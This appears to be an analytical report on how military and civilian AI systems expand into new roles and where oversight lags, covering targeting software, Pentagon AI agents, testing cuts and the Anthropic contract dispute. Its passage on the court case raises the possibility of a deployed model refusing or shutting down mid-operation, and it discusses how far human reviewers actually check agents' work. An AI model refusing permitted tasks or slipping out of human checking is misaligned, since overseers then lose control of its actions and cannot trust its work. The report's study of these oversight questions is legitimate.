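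In the formula, the fixed cost falls for the second job, but the cost of a failure, *L*, can rise enormously, and the failure rate in the first job may not predict much about the failure rate in the second. The Predator had filmed well for years, but that didn't show what its missile would do. In tests on a mock-up of bin Laden's house, the Hellfire went through the wall and buried itself in the ground, so it would probably have spared anyone who wasn't very close. Similarly, 100,000 supply runs can't show whether an armed robot's operator would recognise a soldier trying to surrender.

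### How often does this happen?

Machines usually keep doing their first job, even after some of them move on to others. Ukraine's ground robots still mostly carry supplies and the wounded. They carried out 111,377 missions from January to August 2026, while UNITED24 Media puts the number of assault missions so far only in the dozens.

The 3rd Assault Brigade's figure for all combat tasks is higher, at 2%. If that share applied nationwide and stayed constant, combat missions would still have risen from about 150 in January to 500 in August, because the total number of missions grew so fast. A robot fleet can therefore become much more dangerous to the enemy without its main job changing.

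Many systems never moved beyond their original jobs. Global Hawk has remained an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. The Navy built DASH, a small drone helicopter, to carry torpedoes and nuclear depth bombs, but never used them in combat and cancelled the programme in 1971. The project office's 2006 briefing also featured Gladiator, an armed robot for the Marines, and several armed vehicles for the Army's Future Combat Systems. None of these reached regular service.

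Machines that stay in service through a war usually seem to pick up related jobs, such as marking targets as well as filming them. Moving from an unarmed job to killing is much less common, and when it happens, killing is usually a small part of the machine's work. The Predator and Maven are the big exceptions. This judgement is based on perhaps a dozen systems, most of them famous because their use changed, so it probably overstates how often machines take on new jobs.

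Nobody has reliably counted how many machines move to new jobs, partly because people don't agree on what a new job is. Marking a target with a laser might be a new job for a reconnaissance drone or just a better way of doing the old one. Procurement records list what a force bought but rarely how soldiers later used it. Local improvisation may leave no paperwork, and some of the most important cases were secret at first. Historians also tend to overlook systems that did one job until they wore out.

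To measure how often machines stay in the jobs they were bought for, researchers would have to list every uncrewed system that entered service in a given period, including the cancelled and forgotten ones. They would then compare the job each system's buyers approved with what people were using it for five and ten years later. They would also have to record the share of missions that each new job took up, because otherwise a single armed flight would count the same as a whole armed fleet.

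## Where did military oversight fall behind?

When the Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb disposal robot in 2016, they bought nothing new, so no review stood in their way. That was an oversight gap, a use of a system that no rule, test, record or attentive person effectively covers. Any of those four can be missing:

- No rule applies, because most rules on autonomy cover weapons and leave out reconnaissance, supply and planning systems.
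- Nobody has time to check, because software proposes actions faster than the person in charge can examine them.
- Nobody tests the system properly, because the force needs it urgently or calls it a prototype.
- Nobody records the failures, because each one is too small to matter.

### Rules that stop at weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The original version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), excluded unarmed uncrewed vehicles, mines, cyber tools and munitions that an operator guides by hand. The revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), added any system that is not a weapon system to the exclusions. CNAS (2023) takes the new wording to confirm that the directive does not cover unarmed surveillance drones.

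Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops get it. Among other things, they check that commanders can exercise judgement over the use of force, that the weapon stops or asks for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The weapon needs approval again if its software, mission, surroundings or targets later change substantially.

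Two large groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review: semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defensive weapons such as the Phalanx gun. Both still need testing and a legal review.

International law has a wider test in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine and Russia have joined the protocol, but the United States and Israel have not. The Pentagon does run legal reviews of weapons under its own policy. States don't have to publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them.

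| System | Directive 3000.09 | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply robot | Outside, because it is unarmed | No review, since it isn't a weapon |
| Surveillance drone | Outside, even if it flies and searches by itself | Unclear; it may be a "means of warfare" if it guides attacks |
| Targeting software built into a weapon | Covered, but no senior review if an operator selects the targets | Part of the weapon's review |
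| Separate targeting software | Probably outside, as "not a weapon system" | Disputed; some lawyers count it as a means or method of warfare |

Putting a gun on the supply robot would bring it under the directive, but as long as a soldier picks the targets, it would be semi-autonomous and the senior officials still wouldn't have to approve it. The same goes for SWORDS and the armed Predator. Arming a machine is the change that matters most to the people it could be used against, but it doesn't trigger the strictest review.

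The directive also binds only the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has taken part in armed drone strikes, or to police and border forces.

*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials read the directive as being about drones and munitions when the decision to strike is moving into software. Its proposed definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or runs as software. That would bring fully automatic targeting software under the directive, but not the systems in use today, where a person formally approves each strike. CSIS also suggests covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which, taken literally, could include the software that schedules ammunition deliveries.

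The rules are now changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June memorandum that ordered an update within 90 days, also requires a review every year. In it, President Trump rescinded a 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with its guidance, and ordered a replacement policy, also within 90 days. The rescinded guidance had sorted AI by what it could do to people, whether or not it was part of a weapon. For example, it barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained supervision.

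### A person in charge, with seconds to decide

The best-known reporting on targeting software concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023, Yuval Abraham described in *+972 Magazine* a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. In April 2024, he described Lavender in the same magazine, a system that marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said that its analysts once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that with the new software they could produce 100 in a day.

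Abraham's account of Lavender relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. The military had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the *Guardian* that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own orders.

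The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database that ranks people can work much like a recommendation, and a rule that analysts must check each name doesn't show how long they spent on it. The most important figure is the 20 seconds per name, which outsiders can't verify. If it is right, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At a 10% error rate, some 3,700 of those people would have been on the list by mistake, even though a person was formally in charge of each decision.

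American forces face a similar problem on a larger scale. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief that forces used Maven, the American targeting system, to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the Iran war, with help from xAI's chatbot Grok. That is about one target every three minutes, but the pace doesn't show how carefully anyone checked each target, because teams work in parallel. Twenty teams working around the clock would have had almost an hour for each target, while two teams would have had less than six minutes. The Pentagon would have to publish the number of reviewers, or the time they took, before anyone could judge how careful the checks were.

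The amount of checking needed depends on how often the software is wrong. According to Just Security, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time in early tests, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those results are old, and the current system is presumably much better.

A strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab during the first, fastest phase of the war. Nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error. According to the most recent reporting, commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date. Software can't prevent that if people are in a hurry. The Pentagon hasn't announced that its investigation is finished.

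At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). By then, senators had introduced six bills on military AI. Most rely on human judgement as the main safeguard, but according to Just Security, none fully defines meaningful human control or settles how much time and information an operator needs. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill does require staff to send uncertain or odd outputs for extra human review, which would at least direct attention to the cases that need it. A minimum review time would be easy to specify, but an officer could wait it out without reading anything. Volunteers in the boredom experiment didn't keep watching their screens even when they had hours of spare time.

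### Quick purchases and a smaller test office

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 so that someone other than the buyer would judge whether new equipment works in realistic conditions. Whether the office oversees a programme depends more on the programme's size than on whether the system is armed. Under the 2023 directive, the office approves test plans for the biggest programmes and any others it chooses to oversee. It therefore tested Global Hawk, an unarmed drone, and reported in 2011 that the version it examined couldn't sustain near-continuous surveillance. Neither safeguard is likely to cover a cheap supply robot, because it is unarmed and too small a purchase for the test office to choose to oversee.

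On paper, the directive requires realistic testing of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, however a service buys it, even when the need is urgent. Its rules on fielding also cover prototypes. But the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A weapon that a company developed with its own money may also never go through "formal development" at the Pentagon, so it would need only the second approval.

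Outsiders can see little of this. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify it of waivers, in a section of the defence law for fiscal 2026 reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The requirement doesn't cover systems that never needed a waiver.

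The Predator drone is the clearest case of wartime use getting ahead of testing. In 2001 the test office judged it neither operationally effective nor suitable, partly because it performed poorly in bad weather and broke down too often. The Air Force and the CIA sent it to Afghanistan that autumn anyway. The testers had measured it against the Air Force's requirements, while commanders compared it with having nothing overhead for days at a time. Both judgements were reasonable, but the office had tested the Predator as a reconnaissance aircraft, and it went to war carrying missiles.

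In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the test office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He called much of its work redundant and said the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services run their own tests, so weapons won't necessarily go untested, but there are now fewer testers whose careers don't depend on the programme they are judging. The 2023 directive had given the office many duties for autonomous weapons, including test standards, rules for collecting data after a weapon enters service, and deciding when changed software needs new tests. These duties take more work for software that changes every few weeks than for a missile that stays the same for 20 years.

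In 2026 the pressure has been to move quickly. In NSPM-11 Trump gave the Pentagon, working through the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to produce standard methods for testing national security AI, but he did not name the test office. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a quick rewrite of Directive 3000.09 could put American troops, allies and partners at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the danger if the new version shortened testing or restricted operators' judgement.

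Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that in November Hegseth reissued guidance intended to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. These weapons are hard to oversee because a slow approval leaves troops exposed to drones, while a bad one can field a weapon that shoots down friendly aircraft, as Patriot did twice in 2003.

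The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could widen or narrow this gap. According to Vincent, its organisers are due to discuss special buying powers with Congress by the end of December 2026 and want the command to begin operating by October 2027. They wrote that if Congress passes no law, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has. A single headquarters for drones could set one test standard in place of each service's own. But its approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed systems rapidly and cheaply, and RAND's warning that pressure to protect soldiers can outpace the technology applies to a whole command as well as to a convoy.

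### Failures too small to write down

The US military classifies accidents by injury and cost. Under thresholds that took effect in October 2019, an accident that hurts nobody and does less than $25,000 of damage falls below the lowest class. A small robot that drives into a ditch, or software that sends a truck to the wrong depot, will rarely do enough harm to reach that class.

The record of bomb disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan is patchy. The office that bought them counted repairs without separating worn tracks from robots that stopped responding to their operators, and its two figures for destroyed robots are hard to reconcile. These problems were tolerable while a technician steered every robot and a failure only caused delay, but the record would be a poor basis for deciding whether to let the robots steer themselves.

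The directive requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, so that testers notice when changes in software or surroundings call for new tests, but it has no such requirement for unarmed support systems. A unit's trust in a support system then depends on what its members happen to remember, and they mostly remember the times it worked.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how such trust relates to experience in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After a first answer, some participants learned what a human analyst or an AI system had concluded and could change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn also varied the task's difficulty and the adviser's stated competence. They then compared the answers with how much each person knew about AI.

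People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their competence. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected how much people relied on its advice.

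This is worrying for support jobs, where most soldiers get their first, shallow experience of a machine. A driver who has watched a robot deliver water for three months has lost the beginner's suspicion but hasn't seen enough failures to know what causes them. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this. It surveyed members of the public, whose mistakes in the experiment put no lives at risk, and it compared people who already differed in knowledge instead of following the same people as they learned. Someone who knows a lot about AI in general may also differ from a soldier who knows one machine very well. A better study would follow new operators through their first year and insert known errors into the machine's output.

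### Where oversight worked

Oversight has slowed or stopped several systems. Legal reviews delayed the armed Predator by weeks, the Army never bought a fleet of SWORDS robots, and the Air Force restricted Patriot after the second shooting in 2003. The test office documented Global Hawk's weaknesses the year before the Pentagon tried to retire much of the fleet, although officials gave cost as the reason.

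There may be more successes out of public view. The Pentagon won't discuss individual reviews, so the public wouldn't know if senior officials had rejected a weapon, or if its designers had dropped it because they expected a refusal. Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that receives the requests for review, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements and doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. If designers meet those requirements early, the policy can work without blocking anything. This is plausible, but the public record would look the same if reviewers approved everything.

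The best argument for lighter rules in low-risk jobs is that senior officials have limited time. The directive assigns the review of autonomous weapons to a handful of people who also help run the whole department. If they had to approve every delivery robot and mapping drone, they would either become a bottleneck or start signing without reading, which would weaken the review of the weapons that need it. Delay also endangers soldiers. If approving the PackBot with an explosives detector had taken a year, soldiers would have had to hold the detector themselves in the meantime.

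In NSPM-11, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is learning from autonomous systems in combat. The case for faster adoption is much stronger for a supply robot than for targeting software, where a hurried mistake can kill people who had no say in the risk.

Lighter rules make sense as long as the job stays low-risk. To handle jobs that become riskier, the directive requires a repeat review of autonomous weapons that change substantially, but it has no equivalent trigger for a surveillance drone that starts choosing whom to follow or a planning tool whose map becomes a list of targets.

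## How are armed forces introducing AI agents?

At the start of 2025, roughly 80,000 people at the Pentagon used generative AI (software that writes text, code or images on request), mostly tools the military had built itself. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million staff had used GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models for office work. Both figures come from James Mazol, a senior research official, whose talk Harper (2026) covered in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Mazol thought about half a million people used generative AI nearly every day.

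The total number of users is uncertain. The platform already had almost 1.7 million by 2 July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026), so Mazol's figure may have been out of date. In the same week as Mazol's talk, the Pentagon's AI chief said it had more than 2 million users in seven days, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). Both numbers are large for a platform that opened in December 2025, but they include people who barely use it.

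### Agents for paperwork

GenAI.mil began as a chatbot, with Google's Gemini as its first model. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff build an AI agent by describing the task in plain language. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Bloomberg (*Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026) that agents would start on unclassified networks, because most users were there, and move to secret and top secret networks later. His reason concerns where agents are easiest to roll out, so it fits the rival explanation that machines go first where the task is easy better than the idea that they go first to the dullest job.

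Pentagon staff use AI agents for dull work. Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation, and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would need. Others describe images or analyse financial data. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026), staff built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and ran them 1.1 million times. Users are supposed to review each draft before submitting it.

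That is only about 11 runs per agent. The Pentagon official who gave these figures also said that staff were running agents about 180,000 times a week. This is below the average since launch, which suggests that use fell after an early rush. With 1.2 million people on the platform that April, users averaged less than one run a month. Staff have since created more than half a million agents, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google sponsored. The number of agents is a poor measure of their usefulness, because staff can make one in a short conversation.

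Staff losses and extra work also gave people reasons to use the tools. Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon science official, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that the department had lost some very good people through a resignation programme while the war with Iran added work. One short-staffed team used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and told him it was their best in five years. He doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for the overall gain.

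Michael has offered one estimate, that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 (Fortune, 2026). Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020, according to the same article. If AI saved 195 hours on every report, the Pentagon would save 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 140 people. That is tiny for an organisation of 3 million, so the case for GenAI.mil has to rest on small savings across many other tasks.

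### Planning and targeting did not wait

The Pentagon began trying AI agents on paperwork and combat at about the same time, whereas following the niche-first pattern closely would have meant starting with paperwork. In March 2025, nine months before GenAI.mil opened, its Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a system of AI agents that helps commanders plan operations and test the plans in simulations. The first users were to be the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. That summer the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) dates the Anthropic contract to July.

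On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. It set up seven projects, including two for office work, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, and one for battle management, Agent Network, which runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain runs from finding a target to striking it). Hegseth gave each project six months to show something to its first users. He also wanted new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

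The 30-day target was optimistic, at least for new suppliers. The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

Agent Network launched in June. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners and states that the system does not select or strike targets on its own. By the definitions used here, the agents may act with little direction while they search and sort information, but the system is decision support at the moment of attack. An agent that chooses which options a commander sees still limits the commander's choice.

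There is less evidence from outside the United States. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven targeting system for its operational headquarters, six months after setting out what it needed. In 2024 researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on a free model from the American company Meta. Their paper is evidence of interest and technical ability, but not of Chinese troops using AI agents.

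| Use | What forces run | When it began | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | GenAI.mil chatbots, then home-made agents | December 2025, March 2026 | Strong: over a million users |
| Maintenance and supply | Maven's logistics functions and some home-made agents | Mostly 2026 | Weak: official descriptions, few numbers |
| Intelligence summaries | Agents that turn images into memos; Agent Network | March and June 2026 | Some, with no count of users |
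| Software and cyber defence | Mostly research, such as a DARPA contest in 2025 to find and fix software flaws automatically | 2025 | Good test results, little on military use |
| Planning | Thunderforge; agents that draft staff estimates | March 2025 (contract) | Moderate for drafts, weak for Thunderforge |
| Targeting | Maven, then Agent Network | 2017, June 2026 | Strong for Maven, weak for Agent Network |

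More people in the armed forces use AI for paperwork than for any other task, but paperwork was not its first use. Repair work is dirty and sometimes dangerous, yet Glassman expected AI to be less useful to the many mechanics "turning wrenches", because a chatbot can't do physical work.

### Months instead of years

GenAI.mil reached 1.2 million users about four and a half months after launch. Agents arrived three months after the chatbot, and Agent Network followed three to four months later. The American build-up of bomb disposal robots was fast for hardware, but it took four years to go from 22 machines to over 5,000. The Predator's first missile strike came about seven years after the Pentagon bought it, and the Army is still working on driverless supply trucks a quarter of a century after Congress set its goal.

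This comparison slightly favors software, because trying a chatbot once counts as use, while a Predator patrol took some 170 people. Agent Network also builds on Palantir's work for Maven, which dates from 2017. Counting from that year, the Pentagon took nine years to move from software that labels video to agents that propose targets, about two years longer than the Predator took to go from purchase to first missile strike.

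### Why software spreads faster

An army has to buy each additional robot, but an additional user of an AI model needs only an account, because the user already has a computer and the supplier has already trained the model. Adding users therefore lowers *K/N*, the fixed cost per use in the net-gain formula. In the following example, only the number of users is real. Suppose that contracts, security approval and training cost $200 million a year. With half a million daily users and 250 working days, that is $1.60 per person per day. If an hour of staff time costs $60, the platform covers its fixed costs by saving each person less than two minutes a day. By comparison, the driverless truck in the earlier example had an integration cost of $1,000 per trip.

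Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running it takes computing capacity. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at the conference where Mazol spoke that he was scared by how quickly everyone was putting AI into everything, because there wasn't enough capacity. He wanted smaller models for simpler tasks. Software also needs separate approval for each classified network, so part of *K* recurs every time it moves to more secret work.

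The other advantage is that one model can do very different jobs. Arming the Predator meant modifying it, which gave outsiders a chance to object. A captain who has used an agent to summarise a training exercise can ask it to draft a staff estimate the next morning without anybody buying or modifying anything. Both documents look like paperwork, but a mistake in the estimate can send troops out with too little fuel, so *L*, the cost of a failure, rises while every other cost stays the same. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Pentagon task force already helps combat units such as the 82nd Airborne Division use GenAI.mil.

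### Who may limit what the military does with a model?

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January strategy required "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the following events on a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war with Iran began. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon's information chief ordered its removal within 180 days.

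Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates basic rights. It sees the designation as punishment for its public views on AI safety. The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the military, not a supplier, should control military operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

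Taken at their word, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree mainly about who decides how the military uses Claude, and hardly at all about what those uses should be. "Any lawful use" is a looser limit than it sounds, because US law doesn't ban autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them. But a private company isn't accountable to voters, and officers have good reason not to want a supplier interpreting a contract clause during a war.

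The courts have split on Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which he made under different laws and Anthropic challenged separately. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement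 of restrictions".

A presidential memorandum in June had already dealt with part of the majority's worry by barring suppliers from disabling, degrading or changing a model that troops depend on unless the government approves (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). That rule can't stop a model from refusing a task because of how its maker trained it, which is the harder part of the problem.

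On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, since it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon's technology chief said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, a few weeks after the 180 days ran out. Half a year is quick compared with replacing an aircraft, but it is a long time to depend on a supplier that the Pentagon had officially called a security risk.

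### Do agents make human judgement matter less?

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They treat AI as a tool for prediction, which means using known data to fill in what is missing. A decision also needs data, an action, and judgement about what matters and what is worth risking. As AI makes prediction easier, good data and good judgement should become more valuable, much as cheap cars made good roads more valuable.

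Reliable data and clear goals are both scarce in war. Enemies hide, lie and change their methods, so last month's data can mislead, and commanders often disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected AI to do best at routine administration and logistics, where data are plentiful and goals are clear, and worst at command. The popularity of GenAI.mil for staff work fits their prediction well. Agent Network is an attempt to make AI useful for command too.

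But Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about AI that predicts, while agents also choose and act. An agent that drafts a staff estimate has to make small judgements about which assumptions to use and which shortages to mention, and the officer who signs the draft may never learn what the agent left out.

A defender of their argument could reply that people still make the important judgements, but earlier, when they write the agent's instructions. A Phalanx crew similarly decides in advance when to switch the gun to automatic. The reply is reasonable for a gun with one job, but weaker for an agent that a clerk built in an afternoon for after-action reports and a planning staff later borrowed, because the clerk wasn't thinking about a real operation when writing the instructions.

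If judgement has become more valuable, the Pentagon should want more experienced staff, but it cut its workforce and encouraged the remaining staff to use AI to keep up. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument therefore works better as advice on what a military needs than as a forecast of what it will pay for.

The Pentagon could check whether commanders are still exercising judgement by recording how often they reject or change the options Agent Network gives them. A rate near zero could mean either that the options are excellent or that commanders have stopped checking them. Slipping in a few options with known flaws would help tell the two apart.

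## Do AI agents enter medicine, finance and software in the same way?

Hospitals, banks and software companies are also adopting AI agents, and almost none of the people whose work the agents take over were in danger. Civilian work is therefore a useful test of what decides the order of adoption. One hypothesis is that agents go first to tedious or risky work, following the niche-first pattern. Another is that they go first to work that is digital and easy to check and undo, as the net-gain formula implies for jobs where the worker was already safe.

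The two hypotheses often predict the same thing, because many tasks, such as sorting invoices, are both tedious and easy to correct. Their predictions differ for programming, which is easy to check but which many programmers enjoy, and for watching heart monitors overnight, which is tedious but where a missed alarm can kill. If tedium decides the order, agents should take over the monitors before the programming.

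### Programming came first

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or sending an email) made by agents that customers had built on its Claude models. Software engineering made up nearly half of them, and no other field made up more than a few per cent.

Counting actions exaggerates programming's lead, because an agent may edit the same files over and over. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) counted systems instead. Among 69 agents in use or being piloted, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services, with some agents counted in several fields. The researchers found many respondents through AI events and their own contacts, and some of the researchers work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which may have raised the share for finance. Programming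 probably still leads, but by less than Anthropic's figure suggests.

Few programmers would have called their work dull, dirty or dangerous. A defender of the first hypothesis could say, with some truth, that programming includes plenty of drudgery, such as updating old code, and that agents took over those parts. But every job includes some drudgery, so if a little is enough, no job could count against the hypothesis. The same problem arises with flights, since any flight can count as dull.

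The second hypothesis explains software's lead better. A program either passes its automatic tests or fails them, often within seconds, and programmers keep earlier versions they can go back to. A simpler explanation is that software engineers built the agents and started with their own work. Bookkeeping would help separate the two explanations, because accounts have to balance, wrong entries are easy to reverse, and bookkeepers don't build AI. Finance accounted for only a few per cent of the actions in Anthropic's data, which slightly favours the simpler explanation.

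### What the builders say

Pan and colleagues asked people who had built agents now in use why they built them. Of the 66 who answered, 80% wanted higher productivity and 72% wanted to save working hours, while only 12% wanted to reduce risk. The researchers note that risk reduction takes longer to measure, so some builders may care about it more than the figure suggests. Still, buyers of bomb disposal robots would hardly have ranked saved hours so far above safety.

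The researchers also interviewed 20 teams. Teams reported releasing agents to their own staff first, because mistakes there do less harm and people are around to catch them. This is direct evidence for the second hypothesis, since the teams chose the order for that reason.

Armed forces gave machines decisions where people were too slow, as with the Phalanx gun, but people who use AI agents usually have time to check the work before it matters. In the interviews, only five of the 20 teams needed an agent that responds immediately. The other 15 could let it work in the background, some of them overnight. In the survey, two-thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond.

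In 2025, when the researchers collected their data, about 68% of these agents also took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the limit is probably higher now.

### Easy to check, but do people check?

Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions had a person involved in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible. That supports the second hypothesis, although 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. Claude made these ratings, and Anthropic can't see what its customers do with an agent's work.

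People also hand over more control as they get used to an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval before each action by default. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that new users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they switch from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the higher rate doesn't prove that experienced users catch more mistakes, because someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt.

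People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, which are the hardest to check and probably the most important to check.

Even so, programming agents have spread quickly. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of projects with signs of agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

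Cyber defence has followed programming. In November 2026 OpenAI announced an automated system that had found and confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and written fixes for them. Each flaw would let someone with an ordinary account take greater control of a computer, which a tester can confirm by trying it. Fixes are harder to check because they can break something else. Older defences acted alone for the same reason as Phalanx. Antivirus software, for example, has to block a suspicious file before the file opens.

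### Watching a training run, and writing the code

The best evidence that tedium matters comes from OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish a task without human help. From 1 August to 18 October, they did so an estimated 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and 25% of the time when writing the code that serves finished models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

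Monitoring a training run is much like Predator surveillance, since both involve hours of watching for something that seldom happens. People are easily distracted during this kind of work, as the boredom experiment showed. An agent that never gets bored could do this work better than a tired engineer, even if it understands less.

The gap fits the second hypothesis just as well. An engineer can check an alert quickly, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes. Serving code has to be fast as well as correct, and some of its faults appear only when huge numbers of people use it at once. Some software tasks are therefore much harder to check than others.

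These rates measure how well agents do, not which jobs they got first. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers' better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise.

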